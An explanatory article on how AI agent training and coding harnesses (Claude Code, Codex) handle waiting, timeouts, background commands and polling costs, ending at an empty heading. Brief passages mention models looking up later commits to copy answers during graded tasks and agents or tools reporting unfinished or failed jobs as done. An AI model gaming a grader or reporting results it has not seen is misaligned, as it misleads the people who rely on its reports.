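# Time, waiting and asynchronous events in the training of AI agents

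## How time is handled in agent training episodes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. It reads the result of each action and then produces the next one. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the behavior that led to high scores more likely.

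In most agent training episodes, the environment changes only when the agent acts, and the model receives the result of each action before it generates more text. In everyday use, a software build may take twenty minutes, a colleague may not reply until the next day, and a file may change after the agent has read it. This mismatch causes problems, and researchers disagree about how much to address them through different training and how much through better software around the model.

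### One attempt at a task

For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell them training material. In their account, an environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated application. A task adds a prompt with an objective and a grader that checks whether the model met it. In one of their examples, a bug fix, the model gets a code repository at a particular commit (a saved state of the code) with a failing set of tests, and the grader runs the tests at the end.

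An episode is a complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score. It consists of turns, each made up of one call of the model and the tool calls it makes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, write the first turn as $p_1 = p_0 \oplus r_0 \oplus o_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial prompt, $r_0$ is the model's response, $o_0$ is the environment's observation, and $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The result, $p_1$, is the prompt for the next turn. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool calls, stores this growing text and decides when to call the model again. For most purposes, the text is the only information the model has. If neither the harness nor a tool writes the time into it, the model cannot tell whether the last command took a second or an hour.

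Usually, the grader scores an episode only after it ends, and the trainers then update the model's weights. *TRACE* (2026) notes that such a score can rank a successful attempt above a failed one but cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant ones within the same attempt. If one attempt checks on a build forty times, another checks once, and both end with passing tests, they get the same score. Unless the trainers penalize length, nothing in the comparison discourages the forty checks.

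### The loop and its two waits

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, wrote down the loop behind this kind of training. With a step limit and the final score added, it looks like this:

```
1  history = [prompt, first observation]
2  step = 0
3  while task is unfinished and step < max_steps:
4      action = await model(history)
5      observation = await environment.apply(action)
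6      history = history + [action, observation]
7      step = step + 1
8  score = grade(environment)
```

`await` pauses the program on that line until the result is ready. On line 4, the environment stays in the same state until the model returns an action, whether the model reasons for two seconds or ten minutes. On line 5, the program waits for the tool's observation, which it must add to the history before line 4 can run again.

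An environment that works like this is synchronous. In an asynchronous environment, events and tool results arrive at times the model doesn't control. The strictest kind is a real-time environment, which keeps changing while the model generates its answer. Schneider and colleagues train a model for real-time environments in two video games.

Line 7 is the loop's only measure of time, and it counts steps. Each pass adds one, whether it takes half a second or half an hour. Reinforcement learning has long allowed this. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be any successive stages of decision making. In the widely used software library Gymnasium, the `TimeLimit` component cuts an episode off after a certain number of steps, 500 in the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart.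 Another component measures elapsed seconds, but it records them with the episode's statistics, not in the observation that the agent receives.

Real, or wall-clock, time enters training through timeouts, which cut off a command or a whole episode after a set limit. *VerlTool* (2025), a system for training agents that use tools, allows 90 seconds for each interaction with the environment in its software engineering tasks and 20 minutes for the whole attempt. The system gives an attempt that runs over a score of zero and leaves it out of the weight update. This is a sensible precaution when the cause may be a slow server, but it also means that the model learns nothing from running out of time.

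Agents can be given a wall-clock time limit. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a collection of tests that includes tuning a controller in a simulator, allows between 30 minutes and four hours depending on the task, and each response from the test's software includes the time left. These are tests, though, and a synchronous training loop doesn't need to report the time left.

### One bug in two places

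An agent in training might be asked to fix a function that miscalculates a discount. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment set up for this one attempt. It reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, sees one failure, corrects the edit, runs the tests again and stops.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for this sort of training with small coding models. The environment took about 0.2 seconds per step on average, and the final scoring took 10 to 16 seconds. Commands timed out after 60 seconds, and the agent's whole interaction was capped at 300 seconds. The computer does most of the waiting, idle while the model writes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they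 request.

The same bug could also occur in a company's repository. There, the agent makes the same edit and, at five in the afternoon, opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the shared main branch. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which servers build the software and run the full tests on the change, taking 25 minutes. One test fails, so the agent corrects the edit and CI runs again, this time passing. At nine the next morning, a reviewer looks at the change and asks for a different approach to rounding. By then, colleagues have merged several changes of their own, one of which moved the discount function to another file.

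The 25-minute run is long. CircleCI's *The 2025 State of Software Delivery* (2025), which uses data from the company's own customers, reports a median workflow duration of two minutes. However, CircleCI (2026) estimates that the median team goes through roughly five runs for each change it ships, which would take about two hours at 25 minutes each. The overnight review is also fairly slow. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Even so, DeepSeek's sandboxes have a median lifetime of 15 to 17 minutes, depending on the type, so a typical one would shut down before the first 25-minute run finished.

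The company version of the task needs several things that the sandbox version never exercises:

- The agent has to choose how long to wait. The latency, meaning the time between starting something and getting its result, is 25 minutes here, and nothing on the screen need reveal that. Polling, or checking repeatedly whether the run has finished, would at one check every 30 seconds put some fifty reports of "still running" into the model's history. A single check after three hours would keep the history clean and lose most of an evening.
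- It should do other work in the meantime, perhaps another bug. The loop above has no room for that, since line 5 returns only when the action is over. It takes a tool that starts the job and returns at once.
- It has to recheck old facts. The agent's knowledge of where the discount function lives is a stale observation: it was true when the agent fetched it and may no longer be. Nobody else edits the files in a sandbox, so there a second look at a file that the agent itself has not changed is a wasted step, and training gives no reason to acquire the habit.
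- It has to resume later. Sixteen hours after the agent opened the pull request, something must call the model again and supply enough of the history to go on with. The model must also take into account that a night has passed. Its weights are no help with the date, because they hold little or nothing from after the knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data run out.

Chen, in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, treats such failures as an example of a problem long known in robotics, where a controller that performs well in simulation does worse on a physical robot. Chen's list of mismatches includes tools that time out in deployment and scores based on accuracy but not latency. The comparison is useful because robotics also has remedies, chiefly varying the simulator in the ways that reality varies. It doesn't settle whether agents should learn to wait in a simulator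 at all.

### Why builders keep the world still

Leaving time out of training episodes did little harm for a long time. To explain why, *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes $T_{\rm act}$, the time the agent's interaction takes, from $T_{\rm true}$, the time until the process it started is complete. In mathematics and small coding tasks the two are about equal, because a proof has no background process and a short test finishes by the time its output appears. They differ for operations such as restarting a service on a cluster, where the command returns at once but the machines are busy for another minute. The paper argues that the field's focus on mathematics and code kept people from noticing this "temporal gap". Schneider and colleagues, who want models to train under time pressure, agree that a static environment works well for coding and most computer use.

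Mathematics and coding were the first commercial markets for training environments, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and builders developed their methods there. Demand has since moved towards office workflows and longer tasks. One founder described coding environments that add the issue trackers and code-hosting sites used in a real job, where an agent has to deal with other people and slow servers.

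Builders still have good reasons to keep the environment from changing on its own during an episode. Reinforcement learning for agents usually compares attempts at the same task; Yuan and colleagues ran eight attempts per task. If a simulated coworker broke the main branch during the third attempt, that attempt might score low because of bad luck, and the update would push the weights away from behaviour that may have been good. Trainers could introduce the same disturbance at the same moment in all eight attempts, but the attempts will have reached different points by then. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, starts each attempt in a fresh sandbox that contains everything the tests depend on, so that scores don't depend on the state of an outside network.

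Grading is also simpler in the sandbox, because the grader inspects the final state once. In the company repository, a fix that was correct at five o'clock may conflict with the main branch at nine, so a grader would need a rule about which moment counts. Even a frozen repository can have a similar problem, because its stored history may include commits made after the task's starting point. Barber and Denain's interviewees warned of models that look up these later commits and copy the answer. To prevent this, *LEGO-RL* hides the repository's history during the attempt and restores it for grading.

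Agent benchmarks mostly share this omission, so they are unlikely to expose it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) note in *Gaia2* that in most agent benchmarks the environment changes only when the agent acts. A model can therefore do very well on them without ever having to wait. *Gaia2* instead uses a simulated clock, which the environment keeps and can speed up or move forward.

### A skill to train or a job for the harness

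She and colleagues argue that waiting is a skill. Software can hide a delay with a wrapper that blocks the agent until the job is done, but then the agent can do nothing else. Polling leaves the agent free but fills its limited context with repetitive reports. Either way, developers have to write and maintain rules for every kind of operation. She and colleagues propose having the model predict its own waits, since it can read a command and infer that a small software image will download quickly and an enormous one will not. Schneider and colleagues add that the right amount of thinking depends on how much harm a delay would do at that moment, which a ratio fixed in advance by the software cannot take into account. Froger and colleagues also ran their benchmark with a second harness that could make tool calls in parallel. It saved time and tokens but did not raise the success rate, and they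 concluded that the limits lay in the models, though two harnesses are a small sample for that conclusion.

The opposing case is that the harness can often detect events whose timing the model would otherwise have to estimate. When a job finishes, the operating system or the CI server records it, and the harness can add a message about it to the model's context. The model doesn't need to run until then. This signal is more accurate than even a well-trained estimate that the job will take 25 minutes, and it works with any model. There is some evidence that existing models can handle this arrangement without further training. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which several strands of the same model run at once and share memory, so that one strand can take in new input while another is still reasoning. With this framework, Qwen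 3 models trained in ordinary turns handled streaming video, video games and system monitoring without any training for those tasks. They could also write and change their own strands, though not yet reliably.

Neither case fully covers the company example. An agent that is notified when CI passes must still decide what to do during the 25 minutes before that, and whether its information about the main branch from last night is still accurate. Training also cannot make a model run when no software calls it.

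The model and the harness are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. A talk published by the developer conference AI Engineer (2025) defines an environment as a harness together with tasks and rewards, and recommends training the model inside the harness of the product it will serve. *LEGO-RL* does this with an unmodified coding harness. If that harness sends notifications, the model gets practice using them, and a later improvement is due partly to the model and partly to the harness. Separating their effects takes a controlled comparison, either of one model under two harnesses or of trained and untrained versions of the model under the same harness.

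## Claude Code and Codex: waiting for builds, tests and CI runs

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that run in a developer's terminal, where they read and edit files and run shell commands. Both companies publish the rules their harnesses use to handle slow commands, so readers can trace what happens when a build, a test suite or a CI run takes fifteen minutes, including which decisions the harness makes and which it leaves to the model.

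*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex's agent loop works. Like the training loop, it alternates model calls and tool calls, and it stops when the model writes a message for the user instead of requesting another tool. Bolin calls everything up to that message a turn, though the word otherwise means a single model call. An agent that writes "I'll check back when CI finishes" and requests no tool stops there, and does not resume unless something in the harness calls the model again.

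### A command that outlasts its call

The simplest way to wait is a blocking call, which returns only when the command exits or reaches its timeout. Claude Code's default timeout is two minutes. The model can set a timeout of up to ten minutes on any call, and users can raise both limits.

Suppose the model starts a fifteen-minute test suite this way and doesn't ask for extra time. After two minutes, the harness returns a message that the command did not complete within 120 seconds and is now running in the background. The message includes a task ID and the path of the output file. The model can then read the file, do something else or stop. If the model had asked for the maximum time, which is ten minutes under the default settings, the same thing would have happened at that point.

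Commands that start with `sleep` are an exception, because the harness stops them at the timeout. If a model runs `sleep 900` followed by a command to check CI, the harness stops it after two minutes by default, before the check runs. When users turn off background tasks, the harness stops any command that reaches the timeout.

In Codex, a command can keep running after the call that started it returns. The tool for starting commands takes a yield time, which is how long the call waits before returning whatever output there is. The default is ten seconds. *Allow unified_exec to early exit*, a change to Codex's source code, made the call return as soon as the command finishes, so an `ls` no longer takes the full ten seconds. If the command is still running when the yield time is up, the harness keeps the process alive and gives the model a session number. The model can then type into that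 session with a second tool, `write_stdin`. A call with no text is a poll, which waits for more output.

The developers have raised the limits on that empty poll twice. *chore: clamp min yield time for empty write_stdin* set a minimum of five seconds, up from the general minimum of a quarter of a second. *feat: add configurable write_stdin timeout* raised the maximum from 30 seconds to five minutes, which OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex still lists as the default.

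For a fifteen-minute test suite, the number of polls depends heavily on these limits and on the poll length the model chooses. The starting call covers the first ten seconds, and three five-minute polls cover the rest. Under the old maximum, the same wait took thirty polls. A model that always chooses the shortest poll would need about 180, or somewhat fewer in practice, since the model also takes a few seconds to respond each time.

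The one-line description of the five-second minimum is "After evals, 0 impact on performance". This could mean that the models rarely polled more often than every five seconds, or that few evaluation tasks took long enough for polling to matter. The second explanation would fit the short, self-contained tasks on which developers train and test coding agents.

### Background commands, notifications and the Monitor tool

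If a command is likely to be slow, the model can set an option that runs the command in the background, and the call returns at once. In Claude Code, the model can fix another bug while the tests run. When a background command exits, the model gets a notification that typically contains the exit code and the last lines of output. If the model has stopped by then, the harness calls it again.

In Claude Code, how long a background command can run depends on whether a person is present. Local sessions that someone works in from a terminal, the desktop app or an editor have no limit. In unattended sessions, such as CI jobs and cloud sessions, the limit is 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. When a user launches Claude Code with a single text prompt and no further input, the default is ten minutes. At the limit, the harness stops the command and sends the model a notice with the reason.

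The model can then rerun the command with a longer limit, but the command starts from the beginning, so a 40-minute build in an unattended session would lose its first half hour. Setting a one-hour limit at the outset would have avoided this, but the model would have needed a rough idea of how long the build takes.

A notification sent when a command finishes sometimes comes too late. A test suite may print its first failure in minute two, and the agent could be fixing it while the other tests run. CI is a further problem because it runs on remote servers, and the harness only tracks processes it started.

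Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Monitor tool in April 2026 as an alternative to a sleep loop that keeps the agent occupied. The model writes a small script, the harness runs it in the background, and each line the script prints becomes a new message in the conversation. For a CI run, the script might query the server every 30 seconds and print a line only when the status changes. Polling from the script uses no tokens. If the server can push events, Monitor can avoid polling by listening over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open so that either side can send at any time.

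Every watch has a deadline, five minutes by default and 30 at most. When the deadline passes, the model gets one notice and can start the watch again. During a 15-minute CI run, the default deadline interrupts the model two or three times without any news of the run, which a 20-minute deadline would avoid. If the watch script prints a line only on success, a failed run and a slow run look identical until the deadline.

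### Loops within a session

Claude Code can also repeat a prompt on a schedule with the `/loop` command. If the user asks it to check a deployment every ten minutes, the harness calls the model at that interval. If the user gives no interval, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each check and prints the delay with a reason. Anthropic describes short waits while a build is finishing and long ones when nothing is pending. The model may also use Monitor instead of polling.

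For a 15-minute CI run, a 15-minute delay would be ideal, and an hour's delay would waste 45 minutes. Choosing a good delay requires predicting how long the wait will be, an ability She and colleagues want to train. Because the harness enforces the bounds, a bad guess can't make the agent wait more than an hour at a time or check every few seconds. A self-paced loop should end each round by scheduling the next one or stopping the loop. If the model does neither, the harness wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if it again schedules nothing.

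The other limits mostly concern what happens when the schedule and the session don't line up:

- A scheduled prompt runs only while Claude Code is open and idle. If the model is busy when several runs come due, the harness runs the prompt once afterwards and doesn't make up the rest.
- Recurring tasks expire after seven days, with one final run.
- Most recurring tasks start late on purpose, by up to half the interval and never more than 30 minutes, so that many users' sessions don't all call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. An hourly check on a deployment may thus always come at twenty past.
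- When a user closes a session and resumes it later, the harness restores unexpired recurring tasks that have a fixed schedule. It doesn't restore self-paced loops, and it doesn't restart background commands or monitors.

The last of these is easy to miss. An agent that started a test run and a watch on Friday may resume on Monday with both still in its history, even though neither is still running. For work that has to continue without an open session, Anthropic points users to schedules that run in the cloud.

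### What a fifteen-minute wait costs

In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) work out when an agent does better to stop and be woken. Their company, Corvic AI, builds a shared table where agents post tasks and then stop until an update wakes them. Let $T$ be the length of the wait, $p$ the time between checks, and $c$ the cost of one turn.

Polling every $p$ seconds during a wait of $T$ seconds takes $T/p$ turns, so checking a fifteen-minute CI run every 30 seconds takes 30. Holding the call open takes one turn, but it works only if the timeout is long enough. Ending the turn and being woken takes two turns however long the wait is, one to set up the wait and one to resume. Polling therefore takes more turns than being woken when $T > 2p$, which is a wait of more than a minute if the agent checks every 30 seconds.

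The polling figure is a minimum, because every check adds its report to the history and the model reads the whole history on each turn. If each check adds an amount $h$, then $n$ checks cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c + ih) = nc + h\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With 30 checks, the last term is $465h$. If each check returns a 200-token report (a token is a word or part of a word), the agent reads an extra 93,000 tokens in total, which is tolerable if it already carries a history of 100,000. If each check returns 2,000 tokens of build log, the agent reads an extra 930,000.

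Hunt and colleagues' rule treats every turn as equally expensive, but providers don't charge that way. A provider can store the processed form of a prompt in a cache, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model skips most of the work. Bolin explains that Codex sends the complete history with every request and relies on this cache to keep the computation from growing quadratically. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a standard cache lifetime of five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that wrote or read the entry. A response that takes four minutes to generate therefore leaves about one minute for the next request to arrive.

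This cache expires during a fifteen-minute wait without any turns. The table illustrates the effect with round numbers, pricing cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price and cache writes at 1.25 times that price. It gives costs as multiples of the normal price of reading the whole history once and ignores the growth of the history during the wait.

| How the agent waits 15 minutes | Turns | Cost without a cache | Cost with a five-minute cache |
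|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every 30 seconds | 30 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Poll every 4 minutes | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Hold the call open | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| End the turn and be woken | 2 | 2 | 1.35 |

Being woken is still cheaper than polling every 30 seconds, but by a factor of about two instead of fifteen. It costs more than polling every four minutes, because each of those polls comes before the cache expires and renews it for another five minutes. For waits longer than the cache lifetime, being woken is cheaper only when $T > 13.5p$, instead of $T > 2p$, because resuming on an expired cache costs as much as twelve or thirteen polls that hit the cache. With a check every four minutes, polling is therefore cheaper for waits between five and 54 minutes. For waits under five minutes, the $T > 2p$ rule still holds, because the cache survives and keeps the wake-up cheap.

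Claude Code's scheduler takes the cache's five-minute lifetime into account. A prompt that runs every five minutes is the only recurring schedule it doesn't delay. Each run starts 15 seconds early, because the cache would have just expired if the run started exactly five minutes after the last. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache lifetime at a higher price. If writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price, the extra cost over the five-minute cache is 0.75 times the normal price of processing the history once. That is less than the 1.15 times saved by a single wake-up after a wait of five minutes to an hour.

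All this assumes the agent has nothing else to do. If it spends the fifteen minutes on another bug, its ordinary turns keep the cache alive, and the CI notification arrives in one of them at almost no cost. An agent that polls also learns of the result late, by half the polling interval on average, or two minutes if it checks every four minutes.

Hunt and colleagues tested their cost model with a simulated clock and a small language model. A remote job ran for between ten minutes and 24 hours before returning a six-character code, which the agent had to include in its final reply. Polling every 15 minutes with the full history used 273 tokens for the ten-minute job and 152,025 for the 24-hour one. The board used about 920 tokens at every duration, and a plain script that called the agent once when the job ended used about 205. Hunt and colleagues built the board themselves, so their result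 in favor of the plain script is fairly convincing.

The rule $T > 2p$ is a rough guide. For a check every 15 minutes, it puts the crossover at 30 minutes, but in the simulation polling and the board use about the same number of tokens at one hour (925 and 922). A turn that involves the board uses more tokens than a poll because the agent writes a note about what it is waiting for and a second model reads the board to decide whom to wake.

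### How waiting goes wrong

Most of the documented failures come from single bug reports. A bug report can describe a failure in detail, but it doesn't include the number of waits that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens.

Time limits that the agent didn't plan for can end long jobs. In *bug: Background Bash tasks killed after 10 minutes*, rysweet described a 23-step workflow that ended after about ten minutes each time Claude Code ran it in the background. rysweet read the exit code, 144, as a termination signal, but that signal normally produces 143, so the cause is uncertain. Under Anthropic's current rules, background commands have a default ten-minute limit only in runs started with a single text prompt.

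The opposite problem occurs when a call has no time limit and blocks the main agent. The developer oitray had Claude Code hand work to Codex and saw the session hang for more than 11 minutes during the review of a small plan. oitray's fix polls the job for up to five minutes. If Codex hasn't finished by then, the call returns the job's number and a message that it is still running, so the main agent can carry on. Hunt and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the call stays open for short waits but returns early for long ones.

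An agent may also restart a job that is still running. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described this in *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*. When tests hung, the agent retried them or started further runs. After the user closed the editor, several copies of the test command were still running at high processor load, with no terminal attached. Restarting makes the original problem worse because the copies compete for the same processor and slow each other down. The model chose to retry, but the harness is responsible for the leftover processes, because only the harness has the information that the session has ended and which processes belonged to it.

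Sometimes an agent keeps waiting for a job that has already ended. In *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING"*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the agent polled finished commands for five to ten minutes or more, several times per session, until the user cancelled and pasted in the output by hand. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running* describes a similar fault in Antigravity that occurred nearly every time the agent ran Python tests. That user saw it with two Gemini models and with Claude Opus 4.6, and reasonably concluded that the harness was the cause. Training a model on when to poll would not help if the polling tool returns the wrong status.

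Notifications also fail, and two reports from Cursor suggest that they fail more on long waits. In *Error resuming chat after long background Shell finishes*, the CI watch completed correctly, but the chat did not resume. Cursor called this a known rough edge that can occur when a chat has been idle for a while. In *Agent background shell for monitored loops dies before first sleep interval fires*, an hourly check during a production deployment never ran because its background shell died within minutes. Cursor confirmed that such a shell may not outlive the chat once the agent goes idle. With a short interval, the check fires before the shell dies, so a developer who tests the feature with a one-minute loop wouldn't see the problem.

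Hunt and colleagues report a rate of missed wake-ups for a simulated system in which a language model reads each event and decides which waiting agents it concerns. The model missed 9 of 250 wake-ups (3.6%) and never woke the wrong agent. The researchers consider a missed wake-up the more serious error because the waiting agent then hangs. A fallback timer, like the 20-minute one in Claude Code's self-paced loops, limits the hang to the length of the timer.

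Another group of failures comes from software that treats an idle agent as a finished one. An agent can correctly end its turn while a background job runs, as long as something will wake it, but the program waiting for its answer may treat the end of the turn as the end of the work. *fix: sendAndWait checks backgroundTasks* (PureWeen, 2026) describes this fault in GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent. The agent's idle signal listed the background tasks still running, but the toolkit's send-and-wait function ignored the list in all four programming languages and returned early. CHLK (2026) fixed a similar fault in the open-source agent opencode, which exited with a success code as soon as the agent had handed out its background tasks, orphaning or aborting them.

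Claude Code has a documented rule that can have the same effect on a smaller scale. The main agent can pass a subtask to a subagent, which is a separate run of the model with its own context. If the main agent waits for the subagent in the foreground, any command the subagent started stops when the subagent finishes. So if the subagent starts a build and finishes by reporting that the build is under way, the build stops.

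The remaining failure is reporting a result that the agent hasn't seen. In CHLK's case, the exit code signaled success while the work was unfinished. A model could make the same mistake by treating a test suite's partial output, with every test so far passing, as the final result. Claude Code's message that the command did not complete makes this less likely, but the bug reports don't include how often it happens. The nearest figure comes from Hunt and colleagues, who looked at 16 real cases in which an agent delegated a job. Three jobs failed, and the board recorded all three as done. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why an agent woken by the word "done" should still open the result before it reports anything.

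## A simulated Kubernetes cluster: predicting how long to wait

In a self-paced loop, Claude Code lets the model choose the delay before the next check. She et al. tested how well models choose such delays by having them predict how long operations would take in a simulated cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. Based on the results, they argue that agents should learn to predict waits themselves instead of relying on software that waits for them.

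### The task and its clock

Each episode begins just after the agent has issued one of three commands. The first moves a web application to a new image (the package of files from which a program starts) and takes 35 seconds on average. The second restarts a monitoring database and averages 45 seconds. The third adds copies of etcd, a data store whose copies must agree with one another, and averages 55 seconds. The agent can sleep for as many seconds as it chooses or check the operation. A check returns only "pending" or "done", and the episode ends when it returns "done".

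The three commands are interleaved, so the agent needs a separate estimate for each. For each earlier episode, the prompt lists the command, the time slept and the number of checks, but not when the operation finished. An agent that slept 90 seconds and found the operation done learns that 90 seconds was enough, but not whether 40 would have been.

She and colleagues draw the completion times from Gamma distributions because a cluster operation passes through several stages: Kubernetes validates the request, shuts down old containers, downloads the image and starts new containers. If the length of each stage is exponentially distributed, the stage is equally likely to finish in the next second however long it has already run. A single stage of this kind is often very short, but the total is very short only when every stage is short in the same run, which is rare. Very long totals are rare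 for a similar reason. The totals therefore cluster around a middle value, with a longer tail on the slow side. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the similar example of a machine whose backups take over one after another, so that their lifetimes add up.

If there are $k$ equal stages, each with mean $m$, the total time $t$ has the density

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/m}}{m^k\,(k-1)!},$$

with mean $km$ and standard deviation $m\sqrt{k}$. The standard deviation is thus $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the mean. She and colleagues set $k$, the shape parameter, to 20, which gives standard deviations of about 8, 10 and 12 seconds for the three operations.

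This makes the simulated operations more predictable than the explanation implies. Four equal stages would give a standard deviation of half the mean, or 17.5 seconds for the image update. The formula also requires all stages to have the same distribution, according to Purdue University's *continuous distribution summary sheet*, but downloading an image usually takes much longer than validating a request. Unequal stages make the total vary even more, because one slow stage accounts for most of it.

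### How the score works

The researchers score each episode with

$$\text{score} = n\,e^{(C - T)/T},$$

where $n$ is the number of checks, $T$ is when the operation finished and $C$ is when the agent found out, both counted from the start of the operation. Lower is better, and the best possible score is 1, for a single check at the exact moment of completion. For an operation that takes 35 seconds, four ways of waiting compare as follows:

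| How the agent waits | Checks | Delay in finding out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 10 seconds | 4 | 5 s | 4.61 |
| Check after 30 seconds and again after 36 | 2 | 1 s | 2.06 |
| Check once after 60 seconds | 1 | 25 s | 2.04 |
| Check once after 40 seconds | 1 | 5 s | 1.15 |

The second and third rows show how heavily the score penalizes checking. A second check doubles the score, which is as bad as finding out late by $\ln 2$ (about 69%) of the operation's true duration. That is 24 seconds for a 35-second operation, but more than 16 hours for a 24-hour job, so an agent that follows this score would leave a finished job unnoticed for up to 16 hours to avoid a second check. The effort a check takes doesn't grow with the length of the job in this way, so the score would need different weights for long waits.

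The score also requires the true completion time, which is available in the simulator but generally not to an agent on a real cluster. She and her colleagues say they designed the score to measure a capability, not as a practical recipe for training. A real cluster's records could supply the time afterwards, but software that can record completion can usually also notify the agent.

### What the models did

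Over the first 12 episodes, roughly four per command, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 started with long waits and then shortened them. GPT-5.1 was close to the right time from the start and changed little. Qwen3-next, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, slept 60 seconds every time.

The researchers did not train any of these models, and only the history in the prompt changed between episodes. The prompt also suggested making a conservative first guess and then, after successful waits, reducing the time by perhaps 10 to 20%. The improvement of Gemini and Claude is therefore what one would expect from models that follow instructions. A few lines of code that start at 90 seconds and cut the wait by 15% after every success would produce a similar curve. She and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy is an expert's heuristic. GPT-5.1's early accuracy is better evidence that models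 know something about cluster operations, since the model had no history to draw on, but any first guess of around a minute does fairly well here.

Qwen3-next's fixed 60-second sleep works well here because it happens to suit the range of operation times. If each operation takes exactly its average time, the sleep scores 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 on the three operations. It would score about 148 on a 10-second operation and about 10 on a ten-minute one. She and colleagues rightly don't count the fixed sleep as adaptation. They attribute its success to 60 seconds covering the maximum latency of about 55 seconds, but 55 seconds is the *average* for the slowest operation. Without limits on the completion times, about 32% of those operations would take longer than 60 seconds. The simulation does set limits, but in a longer run with another model, at least one such operation was still unfinished after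 60 seconds.

That longer run, 24 episodes with the model Kimi K2, includes excerpts of the model's reasoning. Its first guesses were 60 seconds for adding etcd copies, 90 for the database restart and 120 for the image update, which is the reverse of the true order. This was partly because the model raised each new guess above the earlier ones to be safe. The researchers also chose the simulated averages, and on a real cluster an image update could well be the slowest of the three. Even so, the excerpts don't support the claim that the model could rank these operations from their descriptions.

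Later in the run, Kimi K2 shortened its wait for the restart from 90 seconds to 45 in steps. It then reasoned that the system had been optimized, and chose 40 seconds. The system hadn't changed. The model had treated its own earlier choices of waiting time as measurements of the cluster. Restarts take 45 seconds on average, and a 40-second wait is too short about two times in three. Changing the harness to record each restart's actual finishing time in the history would probably have prevented this.

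### Should the agent predict its waits?

She and colleagues' main argument for prediction is that a model can tell from a command that a large image will be slow to download, while an estimator that averages past downloads treats all images alike. A model can also look up the size of an image it doesn't know, and this ability to predict should improve as models do.

Image size doesn't always predict how long a start will take. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026), a study of images for serving AI models, found that start time grows linearly with size, for images of up to 140 GB, when the machine has to download the whole image first. When the image was already on the machine, a start took about 11 seconds at every size, though each size was tested only once. An agent therefore also has to know what the machine has stored. The command doesn't include this information, but the agent could get it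 from the cluster with another tool call.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*. Servers that run a model must decide whether to keep a coding agent's context in memory during a tool call, so the paper studies how long these calls take. The researchers replayed commands from public benchmark runs on an idle machine, where the commands finished about ten times faster than in the original runs. Running other workloads on the same machine made most calls several times slower. Among the long calls, the ranking by duration on the idle machine was uncorrelated with the original ranking. Past timings helped only if they came from the same environment, as the history given to She and colleagues' agents did.

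Liu and colleagues propose reading progress from the running tool instead. In one example, a 232-second software build, the harness counts how many of the 66 files the compiler has reached. Halfway through a call, the median error of such estimates was about a fifth of the call's duration, compared with a third for the best predictor based on history. When the call was 90% complete, the median error was under 10%, compared with 80%. They did not test predictions by a language model, which could inspect the machine's load before guessing. But its guess still could not account for a neighboring workload that becomes busy a minute later.

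Kubernetes also has commands that let an agent wait without predicting how long an operation will take. By default, *kubectl rollout status* watches an update until it is done, and *kubectl wait* returns once a stated condition holds. The agent may still need to set a time limit, since the default for *kubectl wait* is 30 seconds, less than the average duration of all three simulated operations. But an upper limit is much easier to choose than an estimate. If the operation takes 35 seconds, a ten-minute limit adds no delay, while a ten-minute sleep wastes more than nine minutes.

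She and colleagues object to such commands because they block the agent. Their own agent is also blocked, because its sleep call returns only when the time is up and the experiment gives it nothing else to do. In practice, a harness like Claude Code can run the waiting command in the background and notify the model when it exits. An agent that predicts the wait perfectly takes two turns, one to sleep and one to check, the same number Hunt and colleagues count for an agent that stops and is woken. If its prediction is off, it takes more turns or finds out late.

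The agent-side approach also needs software to give the model a record of past waits, which the prompt supplied in the experiment. In *Why do agents request sleep terminal commands*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes an agent that waits exactly two minutes for unit tests that take slightly longer, then adds sleeps of 15 or 30 seconds. The user wonders why the agent hasn't learned the duration from earlier runs, but the model had no record of those durations unless the harness kept them in the context.

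### Where estimates remain useful

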